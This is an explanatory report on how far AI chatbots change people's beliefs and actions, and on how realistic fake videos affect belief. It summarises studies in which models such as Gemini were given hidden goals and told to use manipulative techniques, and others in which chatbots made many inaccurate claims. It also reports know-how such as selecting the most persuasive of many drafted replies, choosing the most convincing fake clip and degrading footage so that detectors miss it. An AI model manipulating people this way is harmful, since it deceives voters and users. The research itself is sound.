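Suppose a model chats with a finance minister for a month and lies to him repeatedly, convincing him to default on the country's debt. The European definition clearly covers this, because he is a high-stakes decision-maker. Google's probably does too, if finance is among its identified contexts and the losses are large enough. The rating on OpenAI's 2023 scale would depend on whether the model could do the same to almost anyone. OpenAI's 2026 definition fits the case poorly, since its examples are coordinated campaigns aimed at the public. Liu and colleagues would count it as one shift of opinion, with the same weight as a change of mind about a film.

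| Definition | Content or effect | Conversation or any medium | Individual or population | Absolute or relative harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Content, compared with human work | Any medium | Both, from one person to a whole country | Neither; the levels rank persuasiveness |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Effect on behaviour | Any medium | Mainly populations | Absolute, but with no stated level for manipulation |
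| Google | Effect on beliefs and behaviour | Conversation with the model | Either, if the harm is severe | Relative to a world without generative AI |
| European Commission | Effect on beliefs or behaviour | Any medium, with emphasis on conversation | Large populations or powerful individuals | Absolute, with no figure |
| Liu and colleagues | Effect on opinions | Conversation | Individual people or AI models | Neither; the measure is the shift in opinion |

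## What experiments show about how far AI changes minds

Anyone applying a definition based on effects needs to know how much people change after talking to a model. Researchers have measured this with about 100,000 participants, who discussed policies, candidates, investments and charities with chatbots. The chatbots changed minds, often more than human persuaders did. But the effects shrank within months, and almost all of the evidence comes from people taking paid surveys.

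### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Google DeepMind's own study comes closest to testing a company's threshold. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. Under "explicit steering", the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use particular manipulative techniques. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it a hidden goal without telling it to use those techniques, and told it not to deceive people or invent information. Both groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. The third group read short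 arguments on a set of cards, without AI.

The cards, like the chatbot, favoured one side, so the chatbot's effects would probably look larger compared with a group that had read nothing.

The researchers counted a belief as reversed if it crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side the model or cards favoured. If someone already leaned that way, the belief counted as strengthened when it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Participants could also act on their views. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition or give part of a bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser or stake a small bonus on their chosen investments, and in health, they could ask for advice or pay for a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictional, but participants didn't know this until the end.

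The study reports odds ratios. In the finance experiments, 153 of the 435 card readers who could reverse their belief did so, or odds of 0.54 to 1. Under explicit steering, 327 of 502 did, or odds of 1.87 to 1. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot did no better than the cards.

| Odds ratio against cards (explicit / non-explicit steering) | Public policy | Finance | Health |
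|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief reversed | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Petition or request for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money committed | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The effects on beliefs were large in finance, moderate in policy and weak in health, where the model without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Actions changed less than beliefs, with clear effects only on signing petitions and staking money on investments. About 40 percent of people signed the petition after explicit steering, compared with 34 percent of card readers.

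Part of the difference between topics may come from the cards. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, which made the chatbot look worse by comparison. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable when it discussed health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

The study compares how often each outcome occurred in each country, but doesn't give separate odds ratios by country. The Indian sample differed significantly from the British or American one in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American samples differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Indian participants were more willing to act or commit money on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons pool all the conditions, so they may partly reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions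 or spend a bonus, regardless of who asks. They are still a good reason not to assume that a result from the United States holds in India.

Google had already released some of the Gemini 3 Pro results in the model card and safety report. But Akbulut and colleagues don't say whether the model reached the company's manipulation threshold, or what odds ratio would show that a model had reached it.

### Frequent manipulation and successful manipulation

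The study measured both how often the model used manipulative techniques (propensity) and how much people changed (efficacy). An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one of these techniques in 30.3 percent of the model's messages under explicit steering and in 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering.

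The policy results changed little even with more than three times as many manipulative messages. Across all three subjects, explicit steering did significantly better than non-explicit steering in only 3 of 12 comparisons, two of them in health. Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since people changed their minds less often in conversations where the model used them. People changed their minds more often in conversations where the model disparaged an opposing group or cast doubt on other sources of information.

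The researchers didn't assign individual techniques at random, so these links may not be causal. For example, a model might appeal to fear mainly when someone is already resisting. The AI judge was also unreliable in difficult cases. It agreed with experts on about 95 percent of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57 percent of a harder set.

A developer needs to measure both how often a model sends manipulative messages and how often it changes minds. Counting only manipulative messages could miss a model that changes many minds without them, and people can change their minds because of good advice as well as manipulation. The model was almost as persuasive in policy and finance when the researchers had told it not to deceive anyone, which suggests that much of its effect came from ordinary one-sided argument.

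### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, which tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The model argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

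GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, a gap of about 3 points on the scale. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. The results may disagree because a 3-point difference is hard to detect without a very large sample.

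In the British experiments, tailoring arguments to each person, which is how many people fear AI will persuade, added little. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so developers can make a model much more persuasive without making it bigger.

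The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older of the two GPT-4o versions. A group that couldn't afford a leading model, or couldn't get past its safeguards, might therefore achieve similar results with a free one.

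Providing facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values, a staple of persuasion research, did worse than the basic instruction. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion.

The extra claims were often wrong. Across all conversations, 81 percent of claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent when the researchers told it to focus on information. They estimated that a chatbot combining every effective feature would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

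The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many facts probably runs out of true ones. Training a chatbot to be accurate might therefore reduce its false claims without making it much less persuasive, although a model that checked its claims might make fewer claims overall.

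### Voters in three countries

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to change than opinions about most policies. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversation moved support for the candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Lin's team ran similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, and more than 5,800 people took part across the three countries, according to e-mc2.gr's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*.

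The chatbots had more effect on voters who opposed the candidate than on existing supporters, and they were more persuasive when they discussed policies rather than personality. In a separate experiment with about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, opinion moved by more than 10 points. Voters had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump, which may explain the size of the shift.

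Vargiu and Nai compare the presidential result with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is suggestive, but the presidential result measures average movement towards a candidate rather than votes changed. An average movement of 3 points could mean that 3 people in 100 switched completely, or that everyone became slightly warmer towards a candidate and nobody changed their vote.

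Chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones in every country studied, even though all of them were supposed to stick to facts. A company could therefore give both campaigns the same chatbot with the same instructions and still spread more falsehoods for one side.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). A voter who thought the chatbot was neutral might be less guarded. Suspicion does seem to make AI less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at correcting misconceptions about economics when people saw it as politically biased.

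### Contests with human persuaders

OpenAI's early tests compared its models with ordinary writers and forum users. Newer studies have used stronger human opponents and paid them to win.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants took a quiz while a partner tried to steer them towards one of two answers. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn money by succeeding. Participants earned money for correct answers. They followed Claude 67.5 percent of the time and the human persuaders 59.9 percent of the time.

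The gap was wider when the partner argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers chose that answer 45.7 percent of the time with Claude and 35.4 percent of the time with a human. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the 10-point difference between Claude and the human persuaders is more informative than either rate alone. Claude became less persuasive during the quiz, while the humans did not, perhaps because quiz takers noticed that Claude was sometimes wrong.

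*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several groups of people. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, random members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 7.2. A group of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, and the AI models by an average of 12.9.

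The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of them two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved to 9.7 points, but the gain was not statistically significant. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average.

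When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage and only tied with the coached group. It normally wrote almost 300 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. In the debater study, the AI used fewer emphatic words than people did, and differences in wording didn't explain its lead, although Liu and colleagues had suggested that AI persuades by sounding more certain.

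Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. How much they suspected a partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong. A human debater who wanted to mislead people would benefit from this too, but couldn't make nearly as many claims.

These results apply to typed conversations between strangers. The experiment did not test the effect of a face and a voice, which canvassers normally rely on, or of years of trust, which friends and family doctors rely on.

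### Signatures and donations

A change of opinion has few consequences unless people act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

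Of the eight strategies, providing information about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised the signing rate the least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others raised it by 23.7 points. Across the different versions of the chatbot, effects on attitudes and effects on signing were almost uncorrelated. With only 15 versions in the first study and 8 in the second, the studies could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but there was certainly no strong one.

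One reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. The chatbot changed attitudes mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, and gained signatures mostly from people who already did. An election campaign could use both effects, but a company that tested only whether its model changes opinions would miss that the model was unusually good at getting supporters to vote.

The debater study also tested donations of real money, though the stakes were low. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children tried to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21 pence.

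### How much lasts

Several teams contacted their participants again to see whether the persuasion lasted. In the 2025 study of 707 issues, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the American presidential experiment, about a third remained.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants from the debater study again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

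Most of the effect therefore disappeared, though an average shift of 1.9 points is still surprising so long after one typed conversation. In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy study, the effect barely faded over two months, so persistence may depend heavily on the subject or the kind of argument. None of the follow-ups shows what happens when someone talks to the same chatbot every day. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, or people might learn to discount the chatbot, as the quiz takers seem to have done.

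For an election, timing can matter more than durability. A conversation the night before the vote needs to work for only a day.

### AI models as stand-ins for people

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have one model try to persuade another. The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested ten models this way. In its experiment on attitudes, the share of conversations in which the target model moved towards the persuader's side ranged from 82.2 percent for ByteDance's Doubao to 98.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a second experiment, on manipulating a vote, success rates ranged from 65.3 to 94.4 percent.

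The attitude results look more alarming than the human ones at least partly because they count any movement at all, while the human studies report the average size of the change compared with a control group. Many people's ratings would rise slightly even after a conversation about an unrelated topic.

The target models are also unusually easy to persuade. The Shanghai report attributes the high rates to a "compliance-obedience bias", in which models trained to please users tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. The laboratory succeeded in training small models to resist persuasion, so the score depends heavily on the target and is weak evidence of the persuader's effect on people.

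The models' rankings also differed between the two experiments. Doubao had the lowest success rate in the attitude experiment and the highest in the voting experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first in the attitude experiment but came seventh of ten in the voting experiment.

Simulated listeners may change how the persuader behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with AI, the share of Gemini's messages containing a manipulative technique rose from 30.3 to 64.5 percent under explicit steering, and from 8.8 to 22.3 percent under non-explicit steering. They think this is probably because simulated participants interact differently from real ones.

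Simulations are still useful for finding conversations to examine more closely. But a 98.8 percent persuasion rate against a model doesn't mean that even 10 percent of voters would change their minds.

### A worked illustration: from conversations to votes

Suppose 100,000 voters talk to a campaign's bot, 1 in 30 switches to its candidate because of the conversation, and half of those switches last until election day. These numbers are invented, though the switching rate is roughly what the American presidential experiment would imply if each point of movement meant that 1 voter in 100 had switched. The calculation is:

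votes changed = people reached × share who switch × share of switches that last

100,000 × 1/30 × 1/2 ≈ 1,700

If each of these voters switches from one main candidate to the other, the margin changes by about 3,300 votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. That could decide a close local race but would rarely matter in a national one.

Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the result, so the input with the widest plausible range matters most. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two fixed.

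| Input | Low value | Votes changed | High value | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of switches that last | 14 percent | about 470 | All | about 3,300 |
| Share who switch | 1 in 100 | about 330 × 1.5, or 500 | 1 in 10 | about 5,000 |
| People reached | 1,000 | about 17 | 10 million | about 167,000 |

The low value for lasting switches is the share of the AI's effect on opinion that remained at the ten-month follow-up, and the high value is for a conversation just before the vote. Moving from the low to the high value changes the result by a factor of 7 for lasting switches and 10 for the switching rate, but by a factor of 10,000 for reach.

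Reach is also the least known input. The experiments couldn't measure it, because their participants had already signed up for a paid study. Few people may be willing to spend nine minutes discussing tax policy with a campaign's bot. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. But the number of messages they send is a poor guide to how many people read the replies and keep talking.

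The problem is much smaller for whoever controls a popular chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots each week, and some of them ask about politics. If a developer, or somebody who had tampered with its model, tilted those answers slightly, the change could realistically affect 10 million conversations. The most worrying case may therefore be a weak effect on a very large audience, and the model would score low on a test of how persuasive it is in a single conversation.

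The calculation leaves out the opposing campaign. If both campaigns use equally good bots, many of the switches will cancel out. The calculation also omits supporters whom a bot persuades to vote when they would otherwise have stayed at home, and the petition results suggest this group could be large.

### Whether any model has crossed a threshold

Today's models are clearly past the Medium level on OpenAI's 2023 persuasion scale, which the company has since abandoned. Medium required content about as persuasive as typical human work, and models have beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers, at least in typed conversation. None of the experiments measured an effect on a whole country, so none shows a model reaching High, the level of a "country-wide change agent".

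Google's threshold has several conditions that must all be met, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The change looks systematic, since in the debater study the AI beat people on all ten issues and in 45 of 49 groups of participants. Whether the change is substantial depends on when researchers measure it, since 12.9 points is a lot and 1.9 is not. Behaviour changed too, but only in ways that took little effort, such as signing a petition. Much of the persuasion came from supplying information, and it is unclear how much of that Google would call manipulative. No experiment showed harm on a severe scale, and researchers could not ethically run one that did.

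No published result shows that a model has crossed a threshold for severe harm. Earlier models had already passed the Chinese yellow line, but that line is only an early warning. The results also don't show that every model is safely below a severe-harm threshold, because Google hasn't said how large a change would count.

A more decisive test would have to take place outside a paid survey, among people free to ignore the bot. Researchers could do this harmlessly by having the bot encourage people to vote without favouring a party. They would invite a random half of the people on an electoral roll to talk to it, then check official records of who voted.

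Such a test would have to be enormous. Suppose about half of people normally vote, and talking to the bot gets 1 more person in 30 to vote. If everyone invited talked to it, researchers would need about 3,600 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If only 1 in 20 did, the difference between the groups would shrink to a sixth of a percentage point, and researchers would need about 1.4 million people in each. Making the effect 20 times smaller multiplies the number of people needed by 20 squared, or 400.

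The test would also need to compare an honest bot with one free to use any technique, to measure what manipulation adds. Human volunteers should contact another group, to measure what AI adds to ordinary campaigning. The bots should be versions that rarely refuse requests. Some participants should talk to them repeatedly over several weeks, because people talk to a companion app or a patient scammer many times.

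Google would still have to extrapolate from a harmless action to a harmful one. Researchers could narrow the gap by testing safe actions that demand progressively more of people and measuring how quickly the effect falls as the demands increase. Google would also need to set its pass mark before seeing the results, since it would otherwise be deciding what counts as "substantial" with a finished model ready for release.

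## How a realistic fake video affects what people believe

People treat a recording as evidence that something happened, because a camera can normally film a riot only if there is one. An argument instead gives people reasons to believe something, and they can weigh those reasons without knowing who is speaking. Viewers of the Gosport clip had no reasoning to check, so they had to decide whether a camera had really been there.

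A video can convince people that an event took place without changing their opinions much. In 2021, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues gave 7,609 Americans persuasive political messages as short videos or written transcripts, and compared both with a control condition. People were more likely to believe that an event had occurred if they saw it on video. Video had a much smaller advantage over text in changing their attitudes and intentions. The chatbot experiments mostly measured attitudes, so similar tests could miss much of what a fake video does.

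### Recordings as a check on what people say

Most people learn about public events from what others tell them. Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings help keep those reports honest. A recording can expose a falsehood. In 1974, President Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides vouched for him. Then a tape emerged on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's investigation, and he resigned within weeks. A recording can also settle honest disagreements. Witnesses to President Kennedy's assassination disagreed about how many shots were fired and from where, and investigators used Abraham Zapruder's home film to choose between their accounts.

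Rini thinks recordings matter even more when nobody plays them, because people who know that a phone might have recorded an event have a reason to describe it accurately. That gives their listeners a reason to trust them. This applies mainly to public events, since few people expect to be recorded at home.

Even if realistic fakes fool nobody, they could give officials less reason to tell the truth, because an official could plausibly call any tape a fake. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) quotes Rini's worry that society is "falling down one ledge at a time". People could still rely on video after Photoshop made photographs easy to alter, but Rini wasn't sure what they could rely on once video was easy to fake too.

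Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. Roughly, a video carries information about an event if seeing it should change how likely you think the event is. If anyone can easily make a convincing video of something that never happened, seeing even a genuine video should change your estimate less.

A viewer who believes a genuine clip may be right only by luck. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* compares this to a well-known puzzle in philosophy. A driver passes through countryside full of barn fronts with nothing behind them, happens to look at the one real barn, and thinks "that's a barn". The driver is correct, but would have thought the same about any of the fronts, so many philosophers deny that the driver knows it is a barn.

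### What fakes do to genuine footage

Bayes' rule shows how large the loss can be:

new odds = starting odds × (chance of seeing the video if the event happened ÷ chance of seeing it if it didn't)

Suppose you think there is a 5 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a riot took place in some town last night. You then see a video that appears to show it. If there was a riot, the chance of your seeing such a video might be 50 percent. If there wasn't, the chance might be 0.5 percent, because faking one would take a film crew and a crowd of extras. You are 100 times more likely to see the video if the riot happened, so the new odds are 100 to 19, or about 84 percent.

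Now suppose that anyone can generate a realistic video of a riot from a sentence of text, and the chance of seeing such a video when no riot happened rises to 10 percent. The ratio drops from 100 to 5, the new odds are 5 to 19, and you should be only about 21 percent sure that the riot happened.

A sensible viewer who can't tell whether a video is genuine or fake will give it the same weight either way, so a witness who films a real riot will persuade that viewer no better than a hoaxer would. Fake videos therefore make genuine ones less persuasive, whereas bad arguments mostly don't weaken good ones, because a reader can reject a bad argument for a tax cut and still accept a good one.

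| Belief before the video | After, if the ratio is 100 | After, if the ratio is 5 | After, if the ratio is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 84 percent | 21 percent | 5 percent |
| 50 percent | 99 percent | 83 percent | 50 percent |

How sure viewers are after watching a fake video depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. Weak video evidence of an event they half expected leaves them about as sure it happened as strong video evidence of an event they thought unlikely. Hoaxers therefore benefit from choosing plausible subjects, such as a protest in a town that had one two weeks earlier.

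Hardly anyone does this calculation while scrolling, and people can trust a video too much or too little. Someone who still uses the old ratio of 100 will be 84 percent sure of a riot that probably never happened. If they decide instead that video proves nothing, they will stay at 5 percent even when the footage is genuine. A guilty person can exploit that doubt by claiming that a real recording is fake. A fraudster can also fake a video of someone the victim trusts, and rely mainly on that trust to persuade them. The word "disinformation" covers all four effects, although they have different victims and need different defences.

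### Trust in the source

Some philosophers think this account exaggerates how much people ever relied on the image itself. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) argues that deepfakes are much less worrying once we recognise the role of social norms in how people learn from recordings. *How dangerous are deepfakes?* (2023) summarises the argument by saying that people seldom rely on their eyes alone and also ask where a recording came from. Faked images also have a long history. In 1904, the critic Sadakichi Hartmann noted that nearly every professional photographer used some form of trickery. Unaltered "straight photography" became an ideal only later.

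Suppose the riot clip appears on the website of a broadcaster that is 20 times more likely to publish a genuine clip than a fake one. Multiplying the weakened ratio of 5 by 20 gives 100 again, so belief returns to 84 percent. Easily made fakes would do little harm if people got all their footage from organisations that checked it.

Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disputes Rini's and Fallis's accounts of what would happen if deepfakes became widely available. Sorell also argues that deepfake technology isn't particularly well suited to producing believable political misinformation. Video generators have improved a great deal since 2022, so the second argument needs newer evidence.

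Habgood-Coote's reply works well for television news but less well for the cases that matter most to Rini. In one of them, a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexually harassing her, and he denied it. She then released a recording from her phone, and he soon had to resign. The recording was valuable because the public didn't have to take her word against his. If a recording is only as credible as the person who supplies it, it can no longer help an unknown witness against a powerful person. The witness may still find other support, such as a second recording from a different angle, but Fukuda's accuser didn't need any.

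### Telling current fakes from real footage

Fakes would do less damage if viewers could recognise them. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 American adults each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. They classified 62.5 percent correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) reported 60 percent accuracy among 87 people who judged real clips and clips from Veo 3 and two other generators. Runway, which makes video generators, found that viewers were 57.1 percent accurate when it tested its own Gen-4.5 model.

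Two studies used footage closer to what a propagandist would want. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), student volunteers watched five-second silent clips of people speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 reviewers judged footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. The generators in that second study started from the first frame of a real recording.

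| Study | Subject of the clips | Fakes recognised | Genuine clips recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday scenes | 61.5 percent | 63.5 percent |
| Runway | People, animals, buildings and other subjects | 56.1 percent | 58.0 percent |
| Shykula and colleagues | One person speaking | 52.6 percent | 76.0 percent |
| Liang and colleagues | Crisis events | 60.3 percent | 71.9 percent |

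The results varied widely around these averages, depending on the generator. The students recognised 76.5 percent of the fakes from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 47.5 percent of those from Veo 3.1. They recognised just 25.2 percent of the fakes that LTX 2.3, a free model, generated from the first frame of a real video. They also called 24.0 percent of genuine clips fake, about the same rate as for these LTX fakes.

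A hoaxer can also generate several clips and post only the most convincing one. Of about 16,000 fake crisis clips, 633 (roughly 1 in 25) fooled all five reviewers who judged them. Someone who generated 25 clips and chose well might therefore expect to get one that good.

The students' results show that looking carefully at a clip adds little evidence. They judged 76.0 percent of genuine clips and 47.4 percent of fakes to be real, so a verdict of "real" was about 1.6 times as likely for a genuine clip as for a fake. In the riot example, we assume that the clip is genuine if there was a riot and fake if there wasn't. Looking closely and deciding that the clip seems real would then raise your belief that there was a riot from 21 percent to only 30 percent. The same students were better at recognising an older style of fake, made mostly by swapping or animating faces. At their accuracy on those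 fakes, your belief would rise to 44 percent.

People may be worse at spotting fakes outside a study, where nobody has told them to look for any. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people who watched a deepfake among four authentic videos without any warning were no more likely to notice something odd than people who had seen only authentic videos. But these tests mostly removed the sound and didn't tell viewers who had posted a clip, and either the sound or the source might have helped them spot a fake.

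People who are bad at spotting fake videos often don't realise how bad they are. The least accurate quarter of Xue and colleagues' participants classified 45 percent of clips correctly but had expected to get 59 percent right. On average, participants ranked themselves 12.8 percentile points too high. Overconfident participants were also more willing to share clips they thought were real. The study can't show that overconfidence causes sharing, since people might feel surer about videos they already like.

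### Belief in events that never happened

For years the most direct evidence on false belief came from *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger. Working with industry partners and a professional actor, they made deepfake videos of a political scandal that never happened and compared them with fake audio and fake written reports in an experiment on a representative sample of Americans. *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* reports that the video and the text each deceived 42 percent of the people who saw them, and the audio deceived 44 percent of those who heard it. The deepfakes worsened opinions of their target, Senator Elizabeth Warren, but other fake news and negative campaign advertisements had similar effects, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than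 other fake news, research finds*.

These results count against the idea that people are especially likely to believe video, but the deepfakes were made with software that is now several generations old. Wittenberg and colleagues used ordinary video and found that people believed it more readily than text, so flaws in the early deepfakes may have cancelled out video's usual advantage. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with a current generator to test this.

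Labels are the usual remedy, and the European Union's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a warning removes a fake's influence. In their first two experiments, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official admitting that he had taken a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

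In the first experiment, 53 percent of the people who saw this warning still judged Carter guilty because of the video. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words, and 12 percent judged him guilty. The later experiments also included fakes without a warning and genuine recordings of actors.

| Share who judged the person guilty because of the video | Bribery (second experiment) | Eating meat (third experiment) |
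|---|---|---|
| Fake, no warning | 86.5 percent | 87.5 percent |
| Fake, with the specific warning | 47.1 percent | 56.0 percent |
| Genuine, no warning | 89.7 percent | 83.3 percent |
| Genuine, wrongly flagged as fake | 65.8 percent | 78.9 percent |
| Incriminating words covered | 10.4 percent | Not tested |

In the second experiment, the warning removed about half of the difference between the fake and the control video. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the other half. In the third experiment, half of the participants who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake still cited its content as a reason to think the influencer was guilty.

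The fictional setting is a better reason for caution. Film viewers call a character a murderer even though they know the murder is staged, and participants may have treated Carter in the same way. They also knew little else about him, whereas people could weigh a clip of a real politician against that politician's record and reputation.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, partly addressed this problem by giving participants more information. In two experiments, each with 1,250 British adults, people read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, including statements from a witness, the victim's family and a local politician. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman who claimed to have seen the politician driving the car. A warning again lowered their belief in his guilt, but they still thought him guiltier than people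 who hadn't seen the video did. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people continue to blame the politician after learning that the accusation is fake because the correction doesn't tell them who else was driving.

A fake video can also hurt someone without creating a false belief about an event. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which viewers found altered videos of politicians far less believable than genuine ones, but the politicians' reputations still suffered. The videos may have worked more like ridicule than evidence, which would make this harm closer to ordinary persuasion.

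A platform can't warn people about a fake until someone has identified it, and detection software isn't yet reliable. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation of real from fake. The best scored 69.7. Liang and colleagues simulated what happens to fakes on social media by recompressing them, lowering their resolution and frame rate, and adding a news badge. On average, five versions of specially trained detectors caught 46.0 percent of the fakes before these changes and 1.4 percent after.

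### Doubt about genuine footage

A fake video can make people unsure what is true without convincing them that it is real. One early experiment used a BuzzFeed clip in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump, before the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is supplying the voice. Researchers cut out the reveal and showed the edited clip to 2,005 people. They found no evidence that it misled viewers, but it left many of them uncertain whether it was true. That uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

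More recent findings are similar. Xue and colleagues' participants called more than a third of genuine clips AI-generated, and Liang and colleagues' reviewers did the same in 22.8 percent of their judgements of real crisis footage. Both groups knew that some clips were fake, so they were probably more suspicious than usual. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) tested whether this suspicion carries over to later videos. Its 100 participants first watched either AI-generated or human-made videos, then all watched human-made ones. Seeing realistic AI videos first disrupted their confidence in the authentic ones.

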